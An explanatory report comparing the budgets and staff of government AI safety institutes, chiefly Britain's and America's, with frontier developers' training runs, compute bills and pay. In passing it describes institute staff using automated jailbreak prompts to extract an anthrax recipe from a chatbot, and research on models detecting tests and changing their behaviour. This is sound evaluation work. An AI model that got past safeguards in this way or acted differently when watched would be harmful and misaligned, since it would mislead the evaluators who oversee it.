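# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with frontier developers' training costs, pay and safety staffing

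## What do safety institutes do, and what is being compared with what?

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to block a release. The models are the large trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The institutes are small and the developers are very large, but people can choose pairs of numbers to argue either that governments have fallen behind or that they have not. The meaning of each comparison depends on what an institute is for and what each number counts.

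### Why governments set them up

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them describing AI abilities growing at a pace "surprising even to them". The UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models that April and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

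The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasons for creating the institute. Developers did their own safety research, but without a common standard, and most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests concern national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology better before they made rules for it. The department did not list keeping up with developers' spending as a reason, and when it boasted of its funding, it compared itself with other countries.

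The United States announced its own institute the same month, after an executive order by President Biden, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST (2024) described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the institute first changed course in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it towards national security and foreign AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it took a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which heads its NIST web page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

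Other governments followed, with bodies that do not all resemble the first two. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a body of this kind by October 2024. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Singapore had given the job to an existing research center. The European Union's AI Office tests models too, but it is a regulator that enforces rules across an entire market. A list of "safety institute budgets" can therefore include a laboratory, a coordinating office and an enforcement agency, whose budgets pay for different work.

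### What they do

Most of the work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A New York Times reporter watched four of the UK institute's staff try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused when they asked directly. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a recipe. The staff pass such results to the company that developed the model, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back.

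In one test of capability, the UK institute has a model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and measures how far and how fast the model gets. The institute also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would undermine the other results.

Institutes test some models before release, by arrangement with the developer, and others afterwards. The US center made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also assesses foreign models once they are public, including GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with weights that anyone can download. Most institutes cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026),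 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, criticises this lack of power in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause now before Parliament that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

The money pays for more than testing. The UK institute researches alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and ways to keep control of a somewhat misaligned model, and it gives grants to outside researchers. It also builds free tools, including its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The US center focuses more on standards, all of which are voluntary. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring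 "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as mount a cyberattack.

Institutes also advise governments. The US center works with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Advice costs little beyond salaries, but it may be how an institute has most of its effect, and comparing budgets doesn't measure that effect.

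### Annual budgets, pledges and permissions to spend

An annual budget is what an institute may spend in one financial year. A multi-year pledge is a government's promise of money over several years, which can depend on conditions. When the UK department set up its institute, it promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed that much.

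Comparisons often mix multi-year totals with single-year budgets. Araujo and colleagues put a UK total running to 2030, a single US budget period and one-off set-up funding for the EU and Singapore in the same column of a table. The New York Times compared what looks like a multi-year total for the UK institute with one year's funding for the US center. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compared annual figures for the same two bodies, and the gap was several times narrower. Nothing had happened to either institute in the meantime that would explain the difference. Differing financial years are a smaller problem. The UK's begins in April and the US government's in October, while estimates of developers' spending often follow the calendar year.

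US funding figures may be authorizations, appropriations or budget requests. An authorization is a law that allows a federal body to exist and act, and it may name a sum that Congress can later provide. An appropriation provides the money. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress, that an authorization alone does not fund anything. So even a bill that authorizes a large sum for the US center gives it nothing to spend until an appropriation follows. Congress may also fund something that no law has authorized, because the requirement to authorize first comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. A president's budget request is only a proposal to Congress and provides no money.

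Even a real appropriation can overstate or understate an institute's resources. IFP notes that Congress gave the US center "up to" a certain amount for the 2026 fiscal year, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The center also had a loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP counts part of that loan in the center's working budget, so its figure is higher than the appropriation alone, though either figure is defensible. Britain's AI Security Institute lists its priority access to publicly funded supercomputers separately from its yearly funding, so its headline budget probably understates its resources.

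### Three sizes of computing bill

The figure people usually cite first for developers is the cost of "training" a model, which usually means the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use "development compute" to cover both the final runs and the work that comes before them. That earlier work includes experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, trying ideas that may not work, and training whole models that the company never releases. At the three companies they studied, OpenAI and the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took a minority of the spending on development compute. Three companies is a small sample, but they differ a good deal in size and business model.

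Total compute spending also includes the cost of running finished models to answer customers' requests. The research group Epoch AI separated this cost from the rest of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill and met most of the difficulties that such estimates face. OpenAI reported "training" and "research" separately, but nobody outside the company knew where it drew the line, so Epoch AI had to merge them. The research cost was spread over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two and doubled it. The figure excluded what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

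All of these are yearly bills for using machines. The sums in announcements of new data centers are capital costs, paid up front for buildings and chips that will be used for years. OpenAI rented its computing in 2024, so adding its bill for that year to the construction cost of the data centers it used would count part of the cost twice, because both figures cover the same machines.

### Pay and people

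A salary is what an employee is paid before tax. All-in staff cost adds benefits, overheads and, at companies, stock awards, which can be a large part of the package. For the US center, IFP estimates all-in cost by multiplying salary by 1.8. It calculated that factor from NIST's accounts by dividing the cost of internal operations, excluding grants and outside contracts, by salaries. The method is reasonable, but the result is rough. NIST runs physical laboratories, so its overheads may be higher than those of a team that mostly needs computers. IFP also warns that applying one pay rate to everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists.

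In-house safety staff are developer employees whose main work is alignment, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards or related safety research. This excludes an engineer who spends a tenth of the week on safeguards, as well as a lawyer who reviews safety policy. Someone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests does count, although that work also makes the product easier to sell. Other definitions could be reasonable, and a company that wants to look careful has an incentive to use a broader one.

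Institute staff counts have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The UK institute publishes a count of its technical staff and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, but the New York Times gives about the same number for all the institute's employees, so one of the two must be imprecise. IFP, drawing on bodies such as the UK institute, assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. On that assumption, the choice of count changes the total by roughly 10 to 17 percent, which is tolerable given the greater uncertainty about developers' staffing.

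### The same institute, divided five ways

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute has a budget of $20 million a year, promised for five years. A developer spends $4 billion a year on computing. Of that, $2 billion goes to development compute, including $200 million for the year's only final training run.

| Institute figure | Developer figure | Institute as a share of developer |
|---|---|---|
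| Five-year pledge, $100 million | Final training run, $200 million | 1/2 |
| Annual budget, $20 million | Final training run, $200 million | 1/10 |
| Annual budget, $20 million | Development compute, $2 billion | 1/100 |
| Annual budget, $20 million | Total compute spending, $4 billion | 1/200 |

An institute's annual budget looks ten times smaller when compared with the cost of development compute instead of the cost of the final training run. The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of a hundred, so a government that wants to look serious can quote the first and a critic can quote the last, both with correct arithmetic.

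Each comparison suits a different question. The cost of the final training run is the right denominator for judging whether the institute could afford to train such a model itself, which is not its job. Comparing a year's spending on development compute with a year's institute budget comes closer to what most people seem to have in mind, which is how much money goes into making these systems and how much public money goes into checking them. Total compute spending is a less suitable denominator because it rises with sales, and a model does not become proportionally harder to test as more people use it. Comparing the five-year pledge with a single run is the hardest to defend, since it sets five years of funding against a few months of training.

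A fifth way to calculate the share is to count all the developers an institute watches. If there were five of the same size, the share in the third row would fall from 1/100 to 1/500.

Comparisons of pay and headcount also depend on what is counted. If a scientist at this institute earns a salary of $100,000 and a counterpart at the developer costs $1 million all-in, the gap looks tenfold. Multiplying the public salary by IFP's 1.8 makes both figures all-in and reduces the gap to between five and six times. An institute of 50 people is half the size of a developer's safety staff of 100, but a fortieth of its whole workforce of 2,000.

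One question is how large the gap is between real institutes and developers when the figures cover the same years and the same kinds of cost. The other is whether the size of the gap matters for scrutiny, which spending figures alone can't settle. Testers don't have to repeat a developer's failed experiments, and IFP expects that a set of tests, once built, can be used for many years before it needs major changes. But developers' spending helps determine how quickly new models arrive, and those models bring new abilities that nobody has written a test for yet.

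## How much do governments spend on safety institutes, and how many people work there?

The UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US center has about $10 million a year, enough to employ perhaps 20 to 35 people. Other figures for both bodies, some of them several times larger, differ mostly because people have counted different things. The budgets are also uncertain because Britain has promised its institute another £120 million without saying over how many years, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the US center's budget to $28 million.

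### Britain's £66 million a year

In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute £100 million as a starting sum, not a yearly budget. In June 2026 the institute's website listed £66 million "per financial year", along with long-term commitments of unstated size. The £66 million is about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

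The New York Times reported a much larger figure in May 2026, £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing. That would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year, which is consistent with a multi-year total.

In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Lloyd (2026), answering for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave neither a budget nor a staff count. She described the institute's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its role as coordinator of an international network for AI measurement and evaluation.

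In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government was disbanding the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that peers wanted to know what would happen to science and technology funding during the changeover. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, expected the change to take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure the institute could keep up its momentum. At the end of November the AI Security Institute's website still named the old department as its parent. The reorganisation need not cut anybody's budget, but it will make the institute's funding harder to trace from one year's accounts to the next.

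### The extra £120 million

In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced on 24 October that the institute would get an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, listed the same sum in her account of the Budget four days later. Neither said how many years the money would cover, though the Treasury's announcement also promised £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs.

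The missing period makes a large difference. If the money comes on top of a continuing £66 million, the possibilities look like this:

| Period for the £120 million | Extra per year | Institute's total per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £186 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £96 million |
| Five years | £24 million | £90 million |

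The extra £120 million could nearly triple the institute's annual budget if it covers one year, or raise it by about a third if it is spread over several. A multi-year period seems more likely, because an organisation with a little over 100 technical staff would struggle to spend that much in twelve months unless most of it went on computing or grants. This is an inference, and £66 million remains the only annual budget anyone can cite until the government publishes a yearly figure.

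The same Budget included other funding that could easily be mistaken for the institute's. Koopman describes a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit's work is close to the institute's, but it is a separate body with its own funding. HM Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of the whole package for AI safety and British technology firms, which came to more than £700 million.

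### What the British money buys

If the institute's "100+" technical staff means close to 100, adding support staff at IFP's ratio would bring the total to between 110 and 117. The total could be higher, since "100+" has no upper limit.

Salaries probably take up less than half of the £66 million budget. According to The New York Times, employees below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000. If all 117 people earned that maximum, and IFP's multiplier of 1.8 for all-in cost applied to them, the bill would be about £31 million. Most employees presumably earn less, so the real figure could be much lower, unless the headcount is much higher than 117. The rest of the budget is available for computing, contractors and grants. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, but does not say over what period, or how much of it comes from this budget.

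Having that much non-staff spending matters for the comparison with developers because the institute can redirect it. For example, it could run more expensive tests for a year by giving out fewer grants. A body that spent nearly everything on salaries would have to cut staff to do the same.

Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director of the AI Security Institute in mid-2026. By 29 November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the institute's letter to the prime minister.

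### The US center's $10 million, $11 million and $15 million

Congress funded the US center for the 2026 fiscal year in a spending bill that both chambers passed in January 2026. The explanatory statement accompanying the bill, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's analysis *FY26 Appropriations*, allocates "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the center. The bill directs agencies to follow the statement.

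The $55 million is thus a minimum and the center's $10 million a maximum, though people who repeat the $10 million figure tend to drop the "up to". In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee and described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center (ARI, 2026). ABC News used the same word in November.

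ARI and its co-signatories treat the $10 million as part of the $55 million, which would leave NIST at least $45 million for AI work outside the center. That money does not belong in the center's budget, because other parts of NIST spend it, and much of it goes to measurement science that has little to do with whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. A broader estimate of what the US government spends on measuring AI would include it.

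NIST officials have used a slightly higher figure for the center. Gates and Szakal (2026), who head the agency's budget and planning offices, put its current funding level at $11.0 million in a set of slides, *NIST Budget Update*, but did not explain the extra million.

IFP's $15 million figure combines the full $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, because the loan covers two fiscal years, 2025 and 2026. The loan predates the center's change of direction in June 2025 and had the narrower purpose of developing ways to test models so that federal agencies could adopt AI securely. IFP includes it because that work overlaps with the center's present tasks. The figure's main weakness is that it is out of date, since the 2026 fiscal year and the loan period both ended on 30 September. Unless the fund lends again, the center starts fiscal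 year 2027 with only what Congress provides.

### The request for 2027

For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked for a large increase. IFP reports a request of $27 million, with $16 million of new money on top of an $11 million base. Gates and Szakal's slides give $28.0 million, an increase of $17.0 million on the same base. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the slides give each amount to the nearest hundred thousand dollars. The $28.0 million figure is the better one to use because it comes from NIST itself, but the difference is too small to matter much.

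The administration wanted to expand the center while shrinking NIST, the agency that houses it. Its request would cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14 percent, so the other laboratory programmes would together have to absorb that cut plus the center's increase. The House committee's version of the bill restored a manufacturing programme the president had proposed to abolish, but gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than he requested. Gates and Szakal listed no separate House figure for the center.

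Those slides date from 16 June 2026, before the Senate had produced its version and the two chambers had agreed on a common one. The new fiscal year began on 1 October, and five weeks later ABC News still gave the center's funding as $10 million a year. No final 2027 figure for the center is established as of early December, so the $28 million counts as a request. When Congress misses the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a temporary measure that keeps agencies near their previous funding level, which here would mean about $10 million.

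IFP, which wants a much larger center, argues that roughly 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible and that Commerce Department leaders could move some of it to the center without waiting for Congress. That may be difficult, because the 2026 statement capped the center's share, and Federal Budget IQ notes that the bill bars agencies from reallocating resources except as it provides.

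### Staff and directors at the US center

ABC News calls the center "tiny" and says that it has lost staff, but gives no headcount. Its budget allows a rough estimate of how many people it could afford. IFP puts the all-in cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. In its cost model it then adds 10 percent for other overheads, and on top of that sum another 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Each dollar of staff cost therefore needs about $1.30 of budget:

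- A budget of $10 million would pay for about 22 people.
- A budget of $15 million would pay for about 33.

These figures are estimates, and actual headcounts may differ. Junior and administrative staff cost less than $350,000, the center may have vacancies, and people on loan from elsewhere may cost it nothing. Judging by its budget, the US center appears to be between a fifth and a third of the size of the UK institute, a smaller gap than in funding. The UK institute seems to spend much more per employee on non-staff costs.

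In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Some critics fear this could politicise the center's findings, which it had already stopped publishing by August. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more money. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

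The center's allocation stayed at $10 million while two of its leaders and an unknown number of other staff left, so the budget doesn't reflect those losses. An institute that loses experienced testers can do less with the same money.

### Does the US center get one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget?

The Associated Press story on ABC News describes the center's $10 million as about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The ratio depends mostly on which American figure is used. For the UK institute, the table always uses £66 million a year ($89 million at $1.34 to the pound), which excludes the October increase.

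| US figure | What it includes | Share of the UK institute's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, 2026 | The most that Congress allowed for the center | About 1/9 |
| $11 million, 2026 | NIST's figure for the center | About 1/8 |
| $15 million, 2026 | Appropriation plus half of the loan | About 1/6 |
| $28 million, 2027 | The administration's request | Just under 1/3 |
| $55 million, 2026 | The minimum for all of NIST's AI work, including the center | About 3/5 |

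The Associated Press's one-eighth figure is therefore right, allowing for rounding. If the US budget were exactly $10 million, a one-eighth ratio would require a British budget of $80 million, or about £60 million. Comparing the mismatched New York Times figures of $480 million and $10 million would make the US center look about 48 times smaller.

The last row is the most favorable to the United States, but it overstates comparable US spending. It includes NIST's general research on AI measurement, while the institute it is compared with concentrates on the most dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. Some of NIST's research is similar to that institute's work, so the comparable US figure is probably somewhat above $10 million and far below $55 million.

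The US center's budget may not stay at one-eighth of the UK institute's for long. If the UK's £120 million increase covers three years, the UK institute will have about $142 million a year, and the US center's $10 million would be 1/14 of that. If the increase covers a single year, the fraction falls to 1/25. If Congress grants the full $28 million and Britain spreads its increase over five years, the US center would have nearly a quarter of the UK institute's budget, about six times the lowest of these ratios.

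US federal spending is also about four times British public spending, at about $7 trillion a year compared with about £1.3 trillion. If the US devoted the same fraction of its total government budget to its center as Britain does, it would spend around $350 million a year, some 35 times what the center now gets. IFP calculates the equivalent at $850 million, which looks too high because it implies that the US government's budget is nearly ten times Britain's. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

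### Other governments

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar institutes, and calls the British institute one of the largest and best funded in the world. Australia opened its center only in 2026. Comparable figures for these seven countries' institutes are scarce, and those below are older than the British and American figures, so some will have changed.

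Canada's 2024 federal budget promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The Digital Trust Centre, which hosts Singapore's institute, started with S$50 million in 2022, before the institute existed. South Korea planned for about 30 staff when it opened its institute in November 2024. The European Commission reported more than 125 staff at the EU AI Office in 2025, but that figure includes staff outside the unit that deals with the safety of advanced models.

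| Body | Budget per year | Staff | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$10 million (about US$7 million) | Not established | 2024 |
| Singapore | Not established; S$50 million in all for the host center | Not established | 2022 |
| South Korea | Not established | About 30 planned | 2024 |
| Japan | Not established | Not established | – |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Not established | Not established; whole office more than 125 | 2025 |

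On these figures, Canada's institute had somewhat less funding than the US center, from a far smaller national budget. The table does not support any further ranking.

### What the budgets leave out

The largest omission from the budget figures is probably access to the models. The UK institute does not appear to pay a market price for testing them before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The New York Times reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement.

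Britain's new biosecurity lab gives some idea of what donated access to AI models might be worth. HM Treasury is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using their models. The credits go to the lab, not the institute, and will presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. Even so, a public body's use of AI models can evidently be worth more than its government cash funding. Comparing only cash will understate what such a body can do and miss how much it depends on the companies it tests.

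Accounts differ on how much the AI Security Institute knows about how companies develop their models. The institute says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both could be true if some companies share more than others, or if the institute hears about methods only in general terms.

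The budget figures also leave out publicly funded supercomputers. The institute has priority access to a British computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, about 23 times its yearly budget. The programme serves many other researchers and will run for years, so only the cost of the hours the institute uses should count towards its resources, and that figure is not public. If IFP's model is a guide, the US center's budget has to cover more of its own computing.

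Outside money also supports some of the institute's research. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the institute's main programme for funding alignment research. With that pledge and support from Microsoft and others, the project has more than £27 million in total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about two-fifths of the institute's yearly budget, although the money will probably be spent over more than a year. Some of it may also be counted in the £15 million or more that the institute reports in grants.

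Some staff are paid by other organisations. US agencies can lend employees to the center and go on paying them, an arrangement officials call a non-reimbursable detail. Universities and state governments can also lend people, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP lists both as ways to enlarge the center quickly, but considers them stopgaps. It also expects the center to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the energy and homeland security departments, which already employ the specialists. Other agencies can also buy evaluations from the center, and that money would appear first in the buyers' budgets. The UK institute works in a similar way with Britain's national security agencies, and its £66 million does not include the cost of their time.

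## What does a frontier training run cost, and how do institute budgets compare?

The most expensive final training run in public estimates up to July 2026 used up roughly $400 million of hardware and electricity. That is four or five times the UK institute's yearly budget (£66 million, or about $89 million) and 40 times the US center's $10 million. The yearly computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic are hundreds of times the UK budget and thousands of times the US one. Most of the developer figures are outside estimates or company plans, and changing the method can double them.

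### Pricing a run from its hardware

Developers seldom publish what a model cost to train, so outsiders work it out from the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, set out the method behind Epoch AI's estimates:

1. Find the price of the AI chip that the developer used. Add the rest of the server, which multiplies the chip's price by about 1.6, and then about 23 percent for the network that connects the servers. For Google's own TPU chips the researchers had to estimate a production cost, so those figures are less certain.
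2. Allow for age. New chips keep offering more computing per dollar, so an existing chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year.
3. Charge the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. This is the chip's value at the start, times the number of chip-years used, times 0.322 (the same depreciation expressed as a continuous rate).
4. Add the electricity for the chips and their cooling.

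Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, starting a year after the chips came out. Each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, so the cluster cost $400 million. By the start of training, each is worth about $29,000. The run takes 24 million chip-hours, or about 2,740 chip-years. At a continuous depreciation rate of 32.2% a year, the hardware loses about $26 million in value during the run (2,740 × $29,000 × 0.322). If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, including cooling, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds a little over $1 million.

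The developer in this example needs $400 million of equipment, but the run costs only $27 million because the chips are still useful afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimate a similarly wide gap for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with hardware costing $800 million and the final run costing $40 million.

In the other common method, which is simpler, researchers multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting such a chip from a cloud company. At $2.25 an hour, the invented run would cost $54 million, twice the hardware-based figure. Cottier and colleagues also found that the two methods differ by a factor of two on average. They prefer the lower figures, because big developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates well below the public price.

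The lower figures, however, leave out the cost of the data center building and the people who run it. A rental price has to cover both, plus the cloud company's profit. For a developer that rents at a negotiated price, the true cost is probably between the lower and higher figures.

Neither method includes the cost of researchers. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of staff and experiments over the whole development period. Staff, including their stock awards, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. The range is rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time the listed contributors (284 for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini Ultra) had spent on each model. Still, a comparison that uses only computing costs leaves out a large part of what a model costs, while an institute's budget includes its salaries.

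### Have billion-dollar runs arrived?

Cottier and colleagues applied the hardware method to 41 models that were among the ten largest, by training compute, when they came out. They found that the cost of training such models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. If the trend continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

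Growth since then seems to have been slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, to "hundreds of millions" of 2023 dollars. A tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have given about $740 million. The actual rate was about twofold a year. If it continues, the record would reach between $500 million and $600 million at the start of 2027.

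That is weak evidence that nobody has yet spent a billion dollars on one run. Epoch AI can estimate costs only for some models, and the newest may be missing because their developers keep chip counts and training times secret. Poleg does not name the model that holds the record. At public rental prices, the same run would cost about $800 million, which is close enough to a billion that whether the forecast proves right may depend on the method used to estimate costs.

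Amodei's figure looks too high, at least for OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on final training runs in 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5.

### Final runs take about a tenth to a quarter of development compute

OpenAI's $500 million was 9.6 percent of its 2024 spending on development compute, which Denain and Wu put at about $5 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu check whether OpenAI was unusual. Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. For each model, they divided the number of calculations in its training by the speed the chips achieve in practice, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it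 released a quarter later, since a developer pays for most of the work well before a release.

| Company and period | Development compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40 percent of its spending on final training runs went to one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because they could not also exclude spending on the research that led to those models.

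These results don't fit well with the 2024 paper, in which Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. The newer shares imply a factor of about ten for OpenAI, eight for Z.ai and between four and five for MiniMax. Part of the difference is that the older factor covers the work behind a single model, while the newer one covers everything a company's researchers did in a year, including models it never released. Much of the evidence for the older factor also came from GPT-3 and other models of that generation. The newer factor is better for comparison with an institute, because both sides then cover a whole organisation for a year.

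This is a share of spending, not computation. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers debug or wait for the next experiment.

Any ratio also depends heavily on the choice of developer. The UK institute's $89 million is more than three-fifths of what the Chinese company MiniMax spent on development compute in a year, and about two-fifths of what Z.ai, also Chinese, spent. Those companies' figures are a year or more older than the budget, and their spending has since grown. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 alone.

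### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. They show compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The third quarter alone cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

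The first nine months come to about $19 billion. If the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's annualized figure of close to $40 billion is third-quarter spending multiplied by four, so it overstates the calendar-year total unless spending roughly doubles in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic also paid unusually high prices for computing in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that $5.0 billion of its computing was on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Roughly half the quarter's bill therefore included a premium of unknown size. Paying more for the same computing doesn't create more work for testers, so a ratio based on that quarter somewhat exaggerates the gap.

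Rijo also reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The commitments run for about two decades, and spread evenly over 20 years they would come to about $45 billion a year. The full sum is about 10,000 times the UK institute's budget, but that budget covers only one year.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and the company that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). He put its computing cost in 2017 at roughly $30 million, three times what the US center gets today. The $50 billion is about triple OpenAI's spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

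Both companies' totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI interprets the reported figures to mean that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for development and half for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development in 2025, or 60 percent of the total, and $2.7 billion on serving customers.

That share has probably fallen. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on computing to serve customers for each dollar they paid. At that rate, serving customers in the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion, would have cost over $10 billion, more than the company's entire computing bill. Serving customers must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much. If it now costs 44 cents per dollar of revenue, about a quarter of the computing bill is left for development. If it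 costs 24 cents, the share is still 60 percent. A range of 25 to 60 percent seems reasonable for Anthropic and wide enough to cover OpenAI too.

### How long the institutes' money would last

At $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic spends about $4.5 million an hour on computing and infrastructure. The US center's yearly budget of $10 million would cover a little over two hours of that. The UK institute's $89 million would cover just under 20 hours. (At the $80 million implied by the Associated Press's one-eighth ratio, it would be about 18 hours.)

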